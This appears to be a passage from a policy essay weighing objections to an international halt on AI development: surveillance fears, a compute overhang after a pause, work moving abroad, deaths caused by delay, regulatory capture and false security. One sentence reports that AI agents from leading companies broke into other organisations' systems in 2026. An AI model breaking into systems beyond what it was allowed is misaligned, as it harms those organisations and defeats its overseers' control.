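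The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance company Palantir, expresses a similar fear in religious terms. In 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes them as a warning about government overreach and a one-world state. He had already explained how such a ruler might rise, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025): "You talk about existential risk nonstop." Frightened people would then accept a ruler who promised peace and safety. The Week's *Religion* quotes him as saying that today's Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. (The katechon comes from the same story, but there the restrainer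 holds the Antichrist back.)

Fortune (2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Critics also point out that he often talks about the apocalypse himself while building surveillance technology. These are reasons to be suspicious of him, but they don't address his argument, which doesn't depend on the theology. Fear does expand government powers, and those powers often outlast the emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. It set several new surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then kept renewing them until 2020.

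But Thiel's argument gives no way to tell a false warning from a true one, since people would talk constantly about a real danger too. Anyone who accepted the argument in full would ignore true warnings as well as false ones.

Supporters of a halt can reply that existing arms-control bodies get by with much narrower powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in most of the world's countries with a staff of about 2,500. It has no police, and if a government cheats, the agency can only report this to its members and the UN Security Council. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff, and by 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Neither body watches ordinary citizens, and inspectors who counted chips in large data centres wouldn't have to either.

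The comparison with nuclear arms control has three weaknesses. Arms-control bodies sometimes fail, and the world has survived their failures. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. If one illicit AI could endanger everyone, the authority enforcing a halt would need some way to force a country like North Korea to comply, which the International Atomic Energy Agency has never had. The treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers would also track where AI researchers work, while uranium inspectors don't need to track scientists.

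The third weakness is that a halt becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. As methods improve, AI development needs less computing power, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually the world would resemble Bostrom's thought experiment in which people can make nuclear weapons from materials as simple as a battery and a piece of glass. A two-year halt that covered only the largest data centres would threaten liberty about as much as nuclear inspections do, but a forty-year halt might well require something closer to Bostrom's panopticon.

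Letting development continue could concentrate power too. A company or government that reached far more capable AI before anyone else might be able to dominate the rest without a treaty.

### The rush after a pause

A pause in AI could create a build-up, usually called an overhang, if chips and methods kept improving while nobody was allowed to use them for large training runs. The World Wide Web grew out of a similar build-up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that the web went from an obscure standard to a household name very quickly because people already had computers, and many had modems.

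In an online debate in September 2023, opponents of a pause noted that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years, so a ten-year pause would leave developers with 16 times as much for the same money. They argued that capabilities might leap ahead when the pause ended, giving researchers less time to notice and fix problems at each level of capability. They also argued that during the pause, safety researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. But *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (Bensinger, 2023) defended a pause on large training runs, provided that it came through an agreement among many countries and international companies.

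How big the jump could be depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the world's AI compute grows fourfold each year, as Gan assumes in his model of agreements, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. That is the low end of Barnett's range. Suppose also that limits on research would cut the second figure to 1.5. After three years:

| What stops | Growth in chips | Growth from methods | Possible jump |
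|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 64 times | 27 times | 1,728 times |
| Training and most research | 64 times | 3.4 times | 216 times |
| Training and chip production | None | 27 times | 27 times |
| All of these | None | 3.4 times | 3.4 times |

Without a pause, developers would have made the same 1,728-fold gain over three years, at a rate of 12-fold a year. The pause leaves them no further ahead than they would have been, but it is dangerous because they might make the whole gain in one training run.

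According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump can happen only if the rule both ends suddenly or is evaded, and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. Catching up fully is unlikely, because a very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done a slightly smaller one. A pause also cuts off the money and research help that new models bring.

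*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would also slow down the inputs to AI development. If the biggest customers for AI chips stopped training larger models, chip companies would probably invest less and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters on the post doubted this, because people would still buy chips for games and for running existing AI. One thought that pausing only the largest runs would leave about 90 per cent of the problem. Another multiplied three years of growth in chips, methods and spending and got a jump of about 32,000 times. I find the commenters more convincing about a short pause, because AI companies now have many paying customers, so chip factories would have plenty of orders even without new training.

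There is little historical evidence on whether a technology jumps ahead after a pause. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technical progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* The closest match he found was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once somebody put one in a car, the record rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to its old trend. Heninger concludes that a jump is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. The lack of examples is weak evidence against a jump, though, because few technologies have stopped for years while their main ingredient kept improving.

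In Gan's second model, the compute that builds up during a pause can be either a danger or a resource. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts, which Gan assumes would last 18 months at full speed. Research speed in his scenario grows with the square root of compute, so a company with four times the compute works twice as fast. If the company paused for a year at the start and then went back to spending half its compute on research, his formula implies that the 18 months would shrink to about 11. The year's pause would have delayed AI that outdoes top experts by only five months, and made the dangerous period shorter.

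But the company could resume with only an eighth of its compute on this research and put the rest into safety work. The research would then take the full 18 months. The difference depends entirely on what the company may do after the pause.

The end of a pause therefore needs as much planning as the beginning. Governments could raise the compute limit in steps, with tests at each step. If they let the largest training run grow tenfold a year, even the worst backlog in the table would take more than three years to use up. A guest on Wiblin's podcast prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically when a pause runs out, while a moratorium lasts until somebody decides to end it.

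Some people have argued that the danger of a hardware build-up is a reason to hurry, because progress would have to be gradual if the best models always needed most of the world's chips. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, replies that a build-up can happen without a pause, because once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. The page adds that Sam Altman made this argument for speed in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which makes a build-up larger.

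### Work that moves elsewhere

If one government stops its companies, the work may continue in another country. Researchers could move abroad or rent chips there, and those who worry least about safety would probably be the first to go. They would have hardware to use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. AI Impacts warns that very strict American rules could make American companies irrelevant, which would make the rules irrelevant too.

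In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that capping the leading country's monthly risk makes that country's AI safer but can raise the total risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, so the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems. Rules that reserve fixed shares of compute for customers and safety work spread the delay more evenly.

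The best reply is that a leading country could halt briefly without losing its lead. In the same model, Gan's follower gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, and that help fades as the gap closes, so it needs a full year to catch a leader that has stopped. The leader could halt for longer if it guarded its research better. But nobody has measured the 81 per cent, which is the value required to fit the model's assumptions. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

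The objection also relies on the assumption that the developers who stop are more careful than those who carry on. That may be true, but agents from leading American companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The objection is strong against a long halt by one country but much weaker against an agreement that includes every serious competitor.

### What people lose by waiting

Andreessen counted only the deaths that slower AI would cause. Bostrom (2026) has since made a more careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition stands for ordinary mortality. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but would live another 1,400 if AI ended ageing. Then AI increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone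 is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't claim that such a risk would be acceptable. But in his fuller models, which allow for safety research, quality of life and other complications, accepting a high risk is still often the better choice.

To judge a halt, though, we should compare having AI now with having it later. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more people alive today than it would let die if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at half a per cent should oppose the delay, because it can't lower the risk by that much. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent need only believe that a year of safety work would remove a small part of it. A thirty-year halt would have to lower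 the risk by more than 20 points, so the deaths during a delay are a much stronger objection to MIRI's proposal than to a pause of a year or two.

Nobody knows how much risk a year of safety work removes. In Gan's scenario, one policy cuts the risk from 75 per cent to 8 per cent with a year's delay, but those numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also estimates that under this policy customers would get no AI services for two years and would lose 13 per cent of the services' value over five years. If safety research proved more productive, they would lose about 4 per cent under a gentler policy.

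The calculation changes completely if future generations count, since extinction would prevent them all from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, but acknowledges in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they and other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, finds the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

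In the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprints, Bostrom often favours moving fast to human-level AI and then "pausing briefly before full deployment". This plan also depends on a halt, which would have to work just when a lead over rivals was most valuable.

### Would a halt protect the leaders?

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some historical precedent. An American law ended cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971. The companies had been advertising largely to keep up with each other, so when they all had to stop, they saved money and their profits rose. New companies, meanwhile, could no longer introduce a brand on television.

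A halt might benefit the leading AI companies. They could keep selling their existing models without spending billions on the next ones, and no start-up could overtake them with a better model. Costly safety rules would have a similar effect. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20%.

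But a cap on training lets rivals catch up while the leaders wait at the cap, as AI Impacts points out. A commenter on the overhang post expected this to attract new companies, which could prepare to race the old ones when the pause ended. So a halt would probably protect the leaders' sales but erode their technical advantage. Expensive licences would protect both, so Sacks's complaint fits them better than it fits a halt.

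Governments can reduce the benefit to incumbents by exempting small developers, much as the draft treaty exempts small training runs, or by taxing the profits that companies earn during a halt. A rule that benefits a large company may still be right. When regulators ground a careless airline, both passengers and airlines with good safety records benefit.

### Trusting the brake too much

A government that believed it could halt AI whenever it liked might put off other precautions, such as repairing old software, stockpiling masks or writing liability rules. Geographers describe a similar problem with floods, called the levee effect. A levee prevents small floods, so people tend to build more houses behind it, and a large flood that breaks through destroys more than it would have if nobody had trusted the levee.

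A power to halt AI development can make people less safe if it leads them to relax their other defences. Suppose that, without a halt, those defences would prevent 60 per cent of AI disasters, so 40 per cent get through. If people add a halt that works half the time and keep up their defences, only 20 per cent get through. If they relax until the defences prevent only 10 per cent, 45 per cent get through. They are safer with this halt as long as their defences still prevent more than 20 per cent. With a halt that works only one time in ten, they lose the whole benefit if their defences slip from 60 per cent to about 55.

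The power to halt AI development could easily prove unreliable. The officials in charge might hesitate, a court might block the order, or the model might already have leaked. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* also raised the possibility that a cap on large training runs would give a false sense of security while somebody found a far more efficient design. The post's author replied that people could make the same objection to any good precaution.

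That reply is correct but incomplete. In the 1970s the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks and so cancelled out the benefit. Later research mostly found that they cancel out only part of it, and seat belts save many lives. But drivers know roughly how well a seat belt works. Nobody has tried to stop AI development in several countries at once, so nobody knows how well a halt would work. Governments could learn something by rehearsing. For example, they could order every large data centre to stop training for two days and see whether inspectors could tell which ones had obeyed.

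Halting too early is also risky. The same commenter feared that if a halt stopped models that turned out to be harmless, people who warn about AI would lose credibility. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the government's critics cited this for years. A halt depends on public consent, so a false alarm could make the next halt harder to order.

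The opposite mistake is never to build a brake, for fear of trusting it. In the example, this lets 40 per cent of disasters through, when a mediocre brake and steady defences would have halved the number. This mistake is also harder for a government to correct. If it never recorded where its AI chips went, it can't recover those records quickly in a crisis, whereas it can start to repair neglected hospitals and old software after a scare, although it will have lost time.
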